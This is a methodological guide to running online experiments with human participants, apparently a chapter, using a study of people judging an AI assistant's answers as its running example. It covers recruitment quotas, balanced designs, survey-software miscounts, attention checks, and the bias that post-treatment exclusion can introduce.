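Collins and colleagues recruited 1.7 people for each one they kept in the first study and 1.5 in the second. Most of those dropped had failed quality checks that the paper describes as intentionally strict. The quota itself can also produce a surplus of participants, because several people working on a batch with only one place left may all finish and pass.

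Chi and colleagues also replaced participants who failed the attention checks. Their second experiment needed 540 people who passed, so that five people would answer each of 2,700 questions. Of the 634 attempts, 39 ended in withdrawal, 19 were rejected and one ran out of time. Chi and colleagues approved the other 575, but 35 of those participants had failed the checks, though not badly enough to justify rejection. They paid those 35 and recruited others in their place. In the first experiment, they also replaced two participants whose data a processing error had overwritten. They could make these replacements because they knew exactly how many people each batch still needed.

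In the running example, the researcher could recruit in waves:

1. Open 200 places, ten in each cell.
2. Wait until everyone has finished or run out of time, then apply the exclusion rule and count the usable participants in each cell.
3. Open only as many new places as are missing, and only in the cells that are short.
4. Repeat until every cell has ten.

If one person in ten fails, about 20 places will be unfilled after the first wave and about two after the second. Opening 11 places per cell at the start would be faster, but about six of the 20 cells would still have too few participants and another six would have one too many.

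When participants are recruited in waves, those who join on a weekday evening may differ from those who joined in the morning, and a cell with many failures will contain more people from the later waves. Running each wave at the same time of day helps a little.

A more serious problem is that refilling can hide uneven dropout. Suppose 30 people abandon the condition with counter-arguments because there is more to read, while 10 abandon the other. After refilling, both conditions have 100 people and look balanced, but the people who stayed to read the counter-arguments may be more patient than those in the other condition. The researcher should record how many people started in each cell and report those numbers alongside the final counts.

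Before the study opens, the researcher also needs to set a rule for surplus participants, such as keeping the first ten people in each cell who finish with usable responses. Choosing whom to drop after looking at their answers would let the researcher influence the result.

Xu and colleagues collected three to five answers to each question but kept at most three. They selected these by participant ID with a fixed random seed, so that anyone rerunning the code would get the same selection. Participants completed 18 items on average. If that figure leaves out the attention checks, each question had about four answers, and the limit discarded roughly a quarter of the paid answers.

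The limit made sense for one of their measures, the majority vote. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%, so questions with more answers would have looked easier. Four answers can also tie. But they didn't need to discard any answers to calculate average accuracy. Averaging the answers to each question first, and then across questions, gives every question equal weight.

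### Mixing the batches again for each round

With fixed batches, everyone assigned to a batch answers the same 12 questions. If batch 4 gets a low score, the researcher can't easily tell whether its questions were harder or the 20 people who answered them were weaker.

The remedy is to divide the questions again for each round of participants. In the running example, a round is 20 people, one for each cell. Before each round, the researcher deals the six piles into ten new batches and uses those batches in both conditions. Each round adds one answer per question in each condition, so ten rounds still give exactly ten. In any round, two given questions have roughly an 11-in-119 chance of being in the same batch. Over ten rounds, they share a batch about once, whereas with fixed batches they would share one in every round or never.

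Fresh batches take more work. The researcher has to check 100 batches for questions that reveal each other's answers, and each batch has room for only one person per condition, so replacing a dropout means reopening that exact batch. Fixed batches are good enough for comparing the two conditions, because both conditions contain the same ones and any difference in difficulty largely cancels out. Fresh batches are more useful if the researcher also wants to compare questions with each other, for example to find out which of the assistant's mistakes people miss most often.

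A *balanced incomplete block design* makes the mixing exact. It is "incomplete" because nobody sees everything, and "balanced" because every pair of items appears together for the same number of people. Suppose a researcher wants people to rank seven chatbots but each person has time to try only three. Seven participants are enough if they try these sets:

1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2, 7-1-3

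Each chatbot appears three times, and each pair appears together exactly once. For every pair, one person therefore judges both chatbots, so no chatbot benefits from being compared only with weak ones.

Two equations limit which designs are possible. Let v be the number of items, b the number of participants, k the number of items per participant, r the number of answers per item, and λ the number of times each pair of items appears together. The total number of answers is b × k counted by participant and v × r counted by item, so b × k = v × r. Each item appears in r sets with k − 1 others, and must appear λ times with each of the v − 1 other items, so λ × (v − 1) = r × (k − 1). For the chatbots, the equations are 7 × 3 = 7 × 3 and 1 × 6 = 3 × 2.

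For the running example, the second equation becomes λ × 119 = r × 11. The smallest whole-number solution is 119 answers per question, which would take 1,190 participants in each condition. Exact balance of pairs is therefore practical for comparing a handful of chatbots or interfaces, but not for a large question set, where ten fresh rounds come close enough.

### When each participant sees every condition

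If each person in the running example tried all the conditions, researchers could compare that person's results across conditions, but the person still couldn't judge the same question twice. Researchers can solve this with a *Latin square*, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column.

Suppose the researcher adds a third condition, in which people read an argument supporting the assistant's answer. Each batch of 12 splits into three sets of four questions, each with three right AI answers and one wrong one, and the people who get the batch split into three groups:

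| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Answer alone | Counter-argument | Supporting argument |
| Group B | Counter-argument | Supporting argument | Answer alone |
| Group C | Supporting argument | Answer alone | Counter-argument |

Everyone sees all three conditions, every question appears in all three, and nobody sees a question twice. The number of people who get each batch now has to be a multiple of three. Chi and colleagues' second experiment had 450 opening events in six versions each, so a six-by-six Latin square would fit it.

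Latin squares can also balance order, with the columns standing for first, second and third place in the session, but they don't remove every order effect. In the table above, the supporting argument comes straight after the counter-argument in two of the three groups and never straight after the answer alone. If reading counter-arguments makes people suspicious for the rest of the session, this will affect the supporting-argument condition more than the others. Keeping each person in one condition, as the running example does, avoids this problem but requires more participants.

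### How survey software miscounts

The most common fault is that the software counts people who start instead of people who finish. Qualtrics has a setting called "Evenly Present Elements", which sends each new person to the group with the lowest count. According to an answer in *The "Evenly Present Elements" algorithm* (2024), a thread on the company's user forum, a group's count goes up as soon as it appears on someone's screen. In another thread, *Evenly present the elements under randomizer*, a researcher with four groups reports that ten responses were split 5, 2, 2 and 1. According to the reply, the setting uses its own counter, not the number of completed surveys, and test runs affect that counter too. People who start at the same moment can also upset the balance, according to a reply in *Evenly Present Elements*.

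In the running example, this fault would do little harm by itself. If ten people start in every cell and one in ten drops out, most cells finish with seven to ten people. The researcher can correct the counts by hand, as a user in *Editing counts on the randomizer* was trying to do, or open extra places only in the cells that fell short. The fault matters more if one condition loses many more people than the other.

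According to Gorilla's *Troubleshooting Guide*, its Randomiser has a "Random" mode, which is simple randomization, and a "Balanced" mode, which works like permuted blocks. Neither mode replaces people who drop out. Gorilla's Allocator tool does, up to a maximum that the researcher sets for each group, but only once the dropout's status has changed to "rejected". That requires a time limit or a manual rejection, and without either, the dropout keeps their place in the group.

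The Randomiser and the Allocator also reset their counts to zero whenever the researcher publishes a new version of the experiment, even to fix a spelling mistake. In Gorilla's example, a study needs 50 people in each of two groups and has 45 and 42 when the researcher makes a change. The researcher must set the new maximums to 5 and 8, because leaving them at 50 could let the groups grow to 95 and 92. The Quota Node, described in Gorilla's *Experiment Tree Nodes*, keeps its count across versions and replaces dropouts, but it doesn't assign people at random.

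LimeSurvey can balance groups by counting completed surveys. Plymouth Psychology's *Randomising items, questions and blocks* describes a method in which the software draws a random group for each person, checks whether that group is full, and if so reloads the survey to draw again. This works well with two or four groups. With 20 groups and only one still open, the survey would need 20 draws on average to find it.

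In other systems, a participant who reloads the page may get a new batch or even the other condition. The software should save the assignment under the participant's platform ID when they first arrive and look it up if they return. A custom-built page should also use a single database operation to choose a cell and reserve a place in it, so that two people who arrive at the same time can't take the same place.

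These tools can't account for finishers the researcher excludes later, unless the survey applies the exclusion rule before the end. To get a reliable count, the researcher therefore has to use the data file to count usable participants in each cell and answers to each question in each condition. This count is worth making before recruiting anyone, using about 40 test runs in which colleagues abandon some sessions halfway, refresh others and fail a few checks on purpose. The researcher should then delete the test data, reset the counters, and count again after the first 20 real participants.

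## Writing attention checks and reading their pass rates

To tell which participants are usable, researchers can choose from several kinds of check. Here is an invented example of each for the running example:

| Kind | Example | Passing response |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "Please choose 'Strongly disagree' for this item." | "Strongly disagree" |
| Nonsensical statement | "I eat breakfast on the Moon every weekday." | Any disagreement |
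| Long-text trap | A paragraph about how people look up facts. Near the end, it tells readers to ignore the question below and tick only "Other". | Only "Other" |
| Easy task item | "Which is heavier, a horse or a mouse?" The assistant answers "a mouse". | The assistant is wrong |
| Recall item | "Which subject was your last question about?" | The right subject |
| Minimum time | The researcher flags anyone who judges all 12 answers in under 90 seconds. | Taking longer |
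| Comprehension quiz | "Is the assistant always right, sometimes wrong or always wrong?" | "Sometimes wrong" |

The first five are attention checks, and a minimum time serves the same purpose without asking anything. The quiz is a comprehension check.

Easy task items used as attention checks look like the rest of the study, so participants looking for checks have trouble spotting them. Chi and colleagues formatted six checks to blend into each batch. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, matched eight checks to the theme of their questions, and *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) included two "catch trials" in the task itself. A check can also test something the study depends on. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), which studied errors in automatic subtitles, asked about sounds in the videos to make sure participants had the audio on.

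If the AI assistant answers the easy item correctly, someone who accepts every answer without reading will pass. The running example therefore needs two easy items, one where the assistant is right and one where it is absurdly wrong. Someone who gives the same response throughout will pass exactly one of them, so they will be caught only if both passes are required. The absurd mistake might make people trust the assistant less, so both items should come after the 12 real judgements.

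Recall items can wrongly flag attentive participants when each has a different conversation. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), people talked with a chatbot about immigrants' identities. Nobody failed both of the ordinary attention checks, but so many people missed a question about what the chatbot had discussed that the researchers departed from their preregistered plan. A chatbot words every conversation differently, so a participant may read closely and still not recognise the researcher's summary of it.

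Some studies exclude participants who respond too quickly. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) preregistered the exclusion of anyone who took less than four minutes, and nobody did. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of 486 students for averaging under five seconds per response. In the running example, honest participants finish sooner in the condition without counter-arguments because they have less to read, so the minimum time has to be low enough for a fast reader in that condition.

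### What counts as a fair check

Prolific's policy allows two types of attention check: instructed responses and nonsensical statements. An instructed-response item must tell people exactly what to do, in easy-to-read text, and must not rely on memory or prior knowledge. It should mainly test whether people read the question, rather than the instructions above it.

That last requirement counts against long-text traps. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, which opens with a question about which activities people do most often. The instruction to select the last option and write that they have read the instructions appears several sentences later, so someone who reads only the first two sentences and answers honestly fails.

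A nonsensical statement used as an attention check needs a rating scale with no neutral option, and the researcher has to accept any degree of disagreement as a pass. Prolific's example of a fair statement is about swimming across the Atlantic to get to work. Its unfair example places the 1980 Olympics in Berlin, which people can reject only if they know where the Games were held.

On Prolific, researchers can reject people, and so refuse to pay them, for failing one attention check in a study shorter than five minutes, or at least two in a longer study. Easy task items and recall items are not among the two permitted types of check, so the researcher in the running example can exclude the data of people who miss them but should still pay those people. Prolific also forbids rejecting anyone for spending too little time on a page. A researcher who plans to reject people should switch off automatic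 approval. In one of Chi and colleagues' experiments, nine people failed the attention checks, but Prolific had already approved eight of them.

Comprehension quizzes have stricter rules. They must come at the start, allow at least two attempts and let people reread the instructions. The researcher should ask anyone who fails twice to return the submission, and can never reject people for failing the quiz. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice, followed this procedure, and 12 people failed twice and left before the main task.

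### Placement and wording

The polling company YouGov tested how placement and layout affect one instructed item. The item told people to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested", then asked how interested they were in politics. Half the participants saw it about 30 seconds into an eight-minute survey, and the other half saw it after about five and a half minutes. For half of each group, a line break separated the instruction from the question.

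Placing the check later raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. YouGov had expected a later check to lower it, because people might tire. Removing the line break also raised the pass rate by about 7 points. On a phone, the break can push the instruction off the screen, and 61% of the participants were using phones. Removing it made a bigger difference for people with small screens, although this analysis was not preregistered.

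If the two effects add together, layout and placement alone could move the pass rate by 14 points, or 31 of the 222 people who complete the running example. According to Prolific's *Failed attention checks*, people are also more likely to miss a check that looks like many similar questions around it, especially if they can answer those questions without reading the instructions. A check that blends in therefore also catches people who have sensibly stopped rereading the same instruction.

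The conditions can affect pass rates as well. *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study* gave 543 students checks taken from Perfecto and O'Donnell (2025). The researchers expected a hard-to-read font and a difficult word search to affect performance on the checks. In the running example, counter-arguments add reading and might tire people, so the instructed item should come before the first judgement, while both conditions are still identical.

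### How often checks get people wrong

Suppose 1,000 people take a study and 100 of them are not paying attention. Those 100 each have a 20% chance of passing a five-option check by luck. The other 900 pass 97% of the time, since even attentive people sometimes misread or click the wrong button.

With one check, 873 attentive people and 20 inattentive people pass, so inattentive people now make up 2.2% of the 893 who pass. Of the 107 who fail, 27, or about a quarter, were paying attention.

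Adding checks changes both kinds of error, in a direction that depends on the rule:

| Rule for keeping someone | Attentive people lost (of 900) | Inattentive people kept (of 100) | Inattentive share of those kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the only check | 27 | 20 | 2.2% | 89.3% |
| Pass both of two | 53 | 4 | 0.5% | 85.1% |
| Pass at least one of two | 1 | 36 | 3.8% | 93.5% |
| Pass at least two of three | 2 | 10 | 1.1% | 90.8% |

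Requiring participants to pass both of two attention checks excludes 6% of the attentive people. Excluding only those who fail both excludes almost no attentive people, but keeps more inattentive people than a single check would. Requiring two passes out of three excludes fewer attentive people and keeps fewer inattentive ones than a single check, and takes participants only a few extra seconds.

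In the running example, the strict two-check rule would exclude about 12 attentive people, and replacing them would cost roughly $46. The lenient rule would keep about eight inattentive people. If they responded the same way in both conditions, they would shrink a difference of 30 percentage points by about one point.

The table assumes that the checks are independent once attentiveness is taken into account, meaning that an inattentive person who passes the first check is no more likely than any other inattentive person to pass the second. This assumption easily fails if, for example, the right response comes first in both checks, because someone who always ticks the first option then passes both. If every inattentive person who passed the first check answered this way, requiring both checks would keep 20 inattentive people instead of four.

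Real checks also separate attentive from inattentive people less cleanly. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) that gave each person four instructed items. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, and correlations between pairs of checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47.

Two attention checks can be correlated even when their errors are independent, because attentive people tend to pass every check and inattentive people tend to miss several. Nakamura and Imai show that, with independent errors, the covariance between the checks is d₁ × d₂ × q × (1 − q), where q is the share of people who are attentive, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between attentive and inattentive people's pass rates on the two checks.

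In the invented example, both gaps are 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77. With an average pass rate of 76%, as in the Berinsky data, about 27% of people would be inattentive and the formula would give a correlation of about 0.64. The real correlations are well below that. Either the checks were less accurate than 97% and 20%, or some people's attention varied, so they read one check carefully and skimmed the next. Either way, the table is too optimistic.

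Requiring a perfect score can also misclassify many people. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks with independent errors are enough to estimate how many people were attentive, or had taken in the material, without knowing which people they were. They applied this to an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news, then asked three comprehension questions. On each question, about 82% answered correctly at the first attempt, but only 65.6% got all three right. They estimate that 83.6% had taken in the tips.

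### Reading a reported pass rate

Rules vary widely between studies. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, kept anyone who passed two of three checks. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) excluded people only if they failed both of two or their demographic data were missing. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) and *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) each relied on a single attention check to exclude people. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) combined an attention check with three memory questions, and changed its rule after the first study. Except for Jones and colleagues' students and possibly one or two others, the participants in this table came from Prolific:

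| Study | Rule for keeping someone | Kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, first study | Pass the attention check or any of three memory questions | 481 of 481 | 100% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Pass at least one of two | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | Pass at least two of three | 2,159 of 2,171 | 99.4% |
| *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, five later studies | Pass the attention check and at least one of three memory questions | 1,073 of 1,083 | 99.1% |
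| Xu and colleagues | Three checks, ambiguous rule | 420 of 424 | 99.1% |
| *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* | Pass at least one of two and have demographic data | 491 of 501 | 98.0% |
| *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* | Pass one instructed item | 3,601 of 3,845 | 93.7% |
| Jones and colleagues | Pass all three | 455 of 486 | 93.6% |
| *Generative Gap Filling* | Pass one check | 465 of 499 | 93.2% |
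| *Lost in Transcription* | Pass the audio checks, number of misses allowed unclear | 231 of 250 | 92.4% |
| Zotos and colleagues | Miss no more than three of eight | 106 of 115 | 92.2% |
| *Unpacking Interpretability*, first study | Pass at least one of two catch trials | 100 of 114 | 87.7% |
| *Unpacking Interpretability*, second study | Same rule | 86 of 87 | 98.9% |

Chen and colleagues' participants look more attentive than Jones and colleagues' students, but the difference could come entirely from the pass rule. The students answered 98% of all checks correctly, which, allowing for rounding, means at most 36 misses among 1,458 answers. Because 31 students missed at least one check, at most five can have missed more than one. At least 99.0% of the students would therefore have passed under Chen and colleagues' rule.

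Exclusion rules can be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues excluded participants who "failed to pass 1 out of 3 attention checks", which could mean people who missed any one of the three or people who passed none. If it means the first, only 1% of participants missed even one check, which would be impressive. If it means the second, the 1% figure is much weaker evidence that participants paid attention, because someone could miss two checks and stay in the study.

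Even knowing the full rule isn't always enough to compare pass rates, as the two results from *Unpacking Interpretability* show. The difficulty of the items matters too. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility*, 99.8% of 3,845 people passed an audio check at the first attempt, while 93.7% of the same people passed the instructed item. But anyone who failed the audio check twice had already been turned away, so the 99.8% excludes the people who did worst on it.

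Other studies exclude people who fail attention checks from the reported sample. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) screened out eight people who failed its checks and did not include them in the 600 it recruited. The pass rate is 98.7% if those eight are counted and 100% if they are not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, barred anyone who got either of two attention questions wrong on the first try, so everyone in its final sample had passed too.

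Dropouts cause a similar problem. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied voice conversations with AI. Three of the 873 people who reached the first attention check failed it, and another 186 dropped out before the second. Of the 684 who finished the study, nine were excluded for failing the second check. The paper attributes most of the dropouts to technical difficulties, but any careless people among them had no chance to fail the second check. A useful report therefore gives the number of people who saw each check, the number who passed it, and the number who satisfied the overall rule.

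A pass rate near 100% shows that few people were answering at random. If each of Chen and colleagues' checks had five options, someone choosing at random throughout would have failed their rule about 90% of the time. Only 12 of the 2,171 people failed, so probably no more than about 20 were choosing at random throughout.

Passing an attention check doesn't show that a participant was reading carefully. Nearly all of the Prolific participants in Douglas and colleagues' survey passed each attention check, but about a third didn't meet the wider standard for high-quality data. A participant in the running example could read every short instruction, skip every counter-argument and accept all 12 answers. AI systems can also pass many of these checks.

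### Whether to use checks at all

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, deliberately left attention checks out. They were comparing language models with people on questions about what characters in a story think about each other's thoughts. Citing earlier research, they objected that some people see checks as controlling and fail them on purpose, and that excluding those who fail leaves too few young and less educated people in the sample.

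Their design could tolerate some carelessness. They collected 29,259 responses, about 52 for each version of a statement, and took the majority response to each version as the human answer. If a fifth of the participants had guessed and the rest had been right 70% of the time, 66% of the responses would still have been correct, and the majority would usually have been right. The running example uses average accuracy instead, so every careless participant affects the result.

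*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* offers a method that avoids both objections. Before the experiment, all participants read a short passage about a policy and answer factual questions about it. This is ordinary reading, so they have no trick to resent. In experiments with national samples, people who did better on these questions showed stronger treatment effects, and their scores were largely unrelated to their politics or demographics. Researchers can then estimate how the effect varies with attentiveness without dropping anyone. But in a 15-minute study, the extra reading leaves less time for the main questions.

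A third objection matters more for studies of AI errors. Prolific warns that attention checks can change how people behave later in a study and cites evidence that trick questions make people think more systematically about other tricky tasks. In the running example, a long-text trap at the start could teach participants to look for traps, so they might catch more of the assistant's mistakes than in ordinary use. Random assignment would keep the comparison between conditions fair, but both catch rates could be too high.

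Whether people who fail a check give worse data seems to depend on the check. *Are You For Real* (2023) compared four checks, "Commit", "Purple", "Speed" and "Vegetable", with a control group that had none. Failure rates ranged from 1.1% to 5.2%. Of the 11 people who failed "Vegetable", 91% also failed at least one other quality indicator, compared with 16% of those who passed. For "Speed" the figures were 45% and 22%, so more than half of those who failed "Speed" failed no other indicator.

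*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reviewed the responses of eight people who had failed an instructed item and kept all eight because they had written substantive answers to the main task. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gordon and Cozzolino (2024) found that every type of check they tested was strongly related to separate measures of attention, but that the most common type was poor at distinguishing people with high attention from people with low attention. Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in how researchers judge its participants.

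Lundmark and colleagues ran the largest test, analysing 66 online studies with 194,433 respondents, all repeated tests of newly discovered experimental effects. Forty percent of respondents failed the attention checks. The average effect was 0.05 for everyone, 0.06 for those who passed and 0.02 for those who failed. Excluding those who failed left the number of statistically significant effects at 57, with two gained and two lost. Among those who failed, 22 effects were still significant in the expected direction, so many of them must have read at least some of the material.

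On these rounded figures, the larger effect after exclusion did not make up for the lost precision. Removing 40% of a sample makes the standard error about 29% larger, while the average effect grew by only about 20%. However, the data came from online panels between 2015 and 2019, and exclusion reduces precision much less in a sample where only 2% or 6% fail.

Manipulation checks, which asked what people had read in the experiment, separated strong effects from weak ones best. The gap in effect size between people who passed and people who failed was 0.08, compared with 0.04 for plain instructed items and zero for long-text traps. Asking people whether their own data should be used produced a gap of 0.02, which could have been chance. Different studies used different checks, so some of the differences between checks may come from the experiments themselves. Dropping people who fail a manipulation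 check can also bias the comparison between conditions, since the conditions may affect who passes.

In the running example, the long-text trap is the easiest check to drop. It risks making participants suspicious, it is hard to reconcile with Prolific's rules, and the best evidence shows no benefit from it. Participants would need about a minute in total for a comprehension quiz and one plain instructed item before the first judgement, and the two easy task items at the end.

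## Deciding whom to exclude and what exclusion does to the result

The main reason to exclude careless participants is that they reduce the measured effect. Suppose counter-arguments raise accuracy by 8 percentage points among people who read the questions, but a fraction c of the participants in each condition answer at random. Those people score about 50% in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions falls to 8 × (1 − c) points. If c is 10%, the researcher has to detect a difference of 7.2 points instead of 8.

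If 10% of participants are careless and their responses don't depend on the condition, the measured effect shrinks to 90% of its size among attentive people. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises by about 23% (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23), from 200 to 247. If the checks could pick out every careless person, 222 would be enough, because 200 would remain after exclusions. The same calculation covers anyone else whose responses don't depend on the condition, such as someone who accepts every answer.

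The saving disappears if the rule excludes the wrong people. Excluding a tenth of the sample raises the standard error by about 5%, so the average effect has to rise by more than that to compensate. That happens only if the excluded people show less than about half the effect the others show.

Keeping inattentive participants biases the measured effect in a known direction, towards zero, but excluding people based on anything measured after they are assigned to conditions can bias it in either direction.

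### How exclusion can create an effect

Suppose counter-arguments don't affect accuracy. In both conditions, one participant in five is weak and judges 50% of the answers correctly, while the rest are strong and judge 75% correctly. But counter-arguments are tedious to read, so more of the weak participants stop concentrating when they are shown them. An attention check at the end catches 5% of the weak participants in the condition without counter-arguments and 50% in the condition with them.

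| | Answer alone | With counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 20 weak, 80 strong | 20 weak, 80 strong |
| Average score of everyone assigned | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Excluded | 1 weak | 10 weak |
| Kept | 19 weak, 80 strong | 10 weak, 80 strong |
| Average score of those kept | 70.2% | 72.2% |

Counter-arguments now appear to raise accuracy by 2 points. A larger sample makes the problem worse. With 100 people per condition, this false effect is well within chance variation, but with 1,000 the standard error is about 0.75 points and the effect would be statistically significant.

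Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) argue more generally, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, that if researchers select people on something the treatment could have affected, their estimate is the true effect plus a bias. In the simplest case, the bias is the effect of another trait on the outcome, multiplied by the gap in that trait between the remaining groups. Here the trait is being strong, which is worth 25 points. Strong people make up 80.8% of those kept in one condition and 88.9% in the other, and multiplying 25 by that gap of 8.1 percentage points gives the 2 points. In a real study, researchers don't know who is strong, so they can't calculate the bias, which can be of any size and in either direction.

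Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had selected participants based on, or adjusted for, something that the treatment could have affected.

In the running example, the danger applies to any check that comes after the first counter-argument, to a minimum time, and to dropout, where participants exclude themselves. Losing participants to a technical fault, such as the chatbot failures in Bean and colleagues' study, usually does less harm because an outage affects careful and careless people about equally.

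### Equal exclusion rates do not rule out bias

Exclusion can create a false effect even when each condition loses about the same number of people, although researchers often cite similar losses to defend it. For example, the condition without counter-arguments might be so easy that ten strong participants get bored and fail the check, while the other condition again loses ten weak ones. Each condition keeps 90 people, and their averages are 69.4% and 72.2%. The false effect is now 2.8 points, larger than before.

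Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove this point and illustrate it by repeating an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) with 2,733 people on MTurk. Participants read a fictional report about a possible strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. In the report, nuclear weapons were 90% effective and conventional weapons were 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the condition. Participants then answered a manipulation check on how the two options compared in the report, choosing whether the nuclear strike had no advantage in effectiveness, a moderate one or a large one.

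The original study dropped everyone who failed this check, and found that support for a nuclear strike rose step by step as the conventional option got worse. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was nearly the same at 70% and 45%. The people who failed had seen the fall from 90% to 70% as a large one. That judgement about the report may well have shaped their answers, so dropping them removed part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

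Comparing the remaining groups on characteristics recorded beforehand can expose a problem but can't rule one out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) preregistered a rule excluding people who failed a comprehension check on the instructions for their own condition. The rule left 213 people in the control condition and 242 in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in self-rated financial expertise, initial confidence or initial accuracy.

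The result for initial accuracy is reassuring, because a surplus of weak participants would probably show up there. The other comparisons are less precise than they look. Average confidence was about 61 in both groups, but the data are compatible with a gap of roughly 4 points either way. The paper also says that the criterion was identical across conditions, but the two groups answered questions about different instructions, and one set may have been harder to understand.

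### Checking people before the conditions differ

It is safest to exclude participants before they see anything that differs between the conditions. In the running example, participants take the comprehension quiz and the instructed item first, and the software assigns a condition only to those who pass. The result then applies to people who pass the checks, but both conditions contain the same kind of people.

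Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off in when to ask background questions. Asking them first avoids the bias described above, but it may change how people react to the treatment. Early attention checks carry a similar risk, but with one plain instructed item it seems small compared with the risk of a false effect.

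The two easy task items come after the real judgements, so they are a poor basis for excluding people. In the counter-argument condition, the horse-and-mouse question would come with an argument that reveals the answer, so careless people would pass more often there. The researcher should keep everyone in the main analysis, report how many people failed in each condition, and repeat the analysis without those who failed as a secondary result.

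### Analysing everyone, and working out bounds

Comparing everyone assigned to each condition, whatever they did afterwards, gives the *intention-to-treat effect*. In the invented case with no true effect, both figures are 70%, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. Careless participants still dilute a real effect, but the result measures the effect of showing people counter-arguments, whether or not they read them. Someone deciding whether to add counter-arguments to a product may want that figure, since its users will skip some of them too.

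Researchers can keep the answers of someone who leaves after seven judgements, but they have none from someone who leaves before the first. They can still calculate bounds on how far the missing people could have changed the result. Aronow and colleagues derive such bounds for the people who would pass a check in every condition.

In the invented case, 10% of people failed the check in the counter-argument condition. Up to ten of the 99 people kept in the other condition might therefore have failed if they had read counter-arguments. Nobody knows which ten, so the researcher calculates the average without the ten lowest scores, then recalculates it without the ten highest instead. The researcher does the same for the 90 people kept in the counter-argument condition, but removes only one score each time. In general, with two conditions, the share to trim from each is the other condition's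 failure rate divided by its own pass rate.

With typical scores on 12 questions, the effect could then lie anywhere from about −2 to +5 points. That range includes the true value of zero, but it is almost as wide as the 8-point effect the researcher hoped to detect, even though the rule excluded only 11 of 200 people.

### Estimating the effect among attentive people

Nakamura and Imai use their estimate of the share of attentive people to work out the treatment's effect on those people. They measure the dilution and reverse it:

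1. Compare everyone assigned to the two conditions. Suppose the difference is 7.2 points.
2. Use three checks to estimate the share of people who were attentive in the treatment condition. Suppose it is 90%.
3. Divide the first number by the second, which gives 8 points.

The second step needs three checks so that the data supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With three checks, the seven unknowns are the share of attentive people and, for each check, the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people. Three checks produce eight possible patterns of passes and failures, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. Two checks would supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

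To solve the equations, Nakamura and Imai make two matrices showing how many people had each combination of results on the first two checks. The first matrix counts everyone, and the second counts only people who passed the third check. Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives a matrix whose two eigenvalues are the third check's pass rates among attentive and inattentive people. They can then solve for the other unknowns.

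Dividing by the share who pass all three checks instead would inflate the result. With the earlier pass rates of 97% and 20%, that share would be only 82%, and 7.2 divided by 0.82 is 8.8 points.

The method rests on six assumptions:

1. One person's condition doesn't affect anyone else.
2. Assignment is random.
3. The treatment has no average effect on people who would be inattentive in either condition.
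4. The treatment never makes anyone less attentive.
5. Among treated people who are equally attentive and have the same recorded background characteristics, passing one check says nothing about passing another.
6. The treated group contains both attentive and inattentive people, and attentive people are more likely to pass each check.

The fourth assumption is doubtful when counter-arguments are tedious, because they may cause some people to stop concentrating. But it holds automatically if "attentive" means attentive before the conditions diverge. The fifth fails for the two easy task items in the running example, because someone who accepts every answer passes one and fails the other. To use this method, a researcher needs three checks whose results don't depend on the same habit.

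Nakamura and Imai also provide a test of whether the checks distinguish attentive people at all, based on whether every pair of checks is correlated. A shared habit could also produce a correlation, so the test doesn't confirm the fifth assumption.

They applied the method to 376 people from the Berinsky experiment, who had read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at a university. An article stressing public safety lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points compared with one stressing free speech. Among people who passed all four checks, the drop was 39.7 points. With the new method, the estimated drop among attentive people was 47.9 points. That estimate is a third larger than the one for everyone, but its confidence interval is about 50% wider, so the method did not make the effect easier to detect. The method suits researchers who want to know how large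 the effect is among attentive people, while others need only the first step.

### Three exclusion rules side by side

*Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* reports its results under several exclusion rules. Participants in its second experiment watched a short television interview with a fictional congresswoman or congressman, who spoke in either a measured or an outraged tone. The raw file had 3,866 rows. The researchers removed two test runs, 18 people who left before assignment because they declined consent or were ineligible, and one duplicate. The remaining 3,845 people had all been assigned and finished the study. Of these, 3,601 passed the instructed item and formed the main sample.

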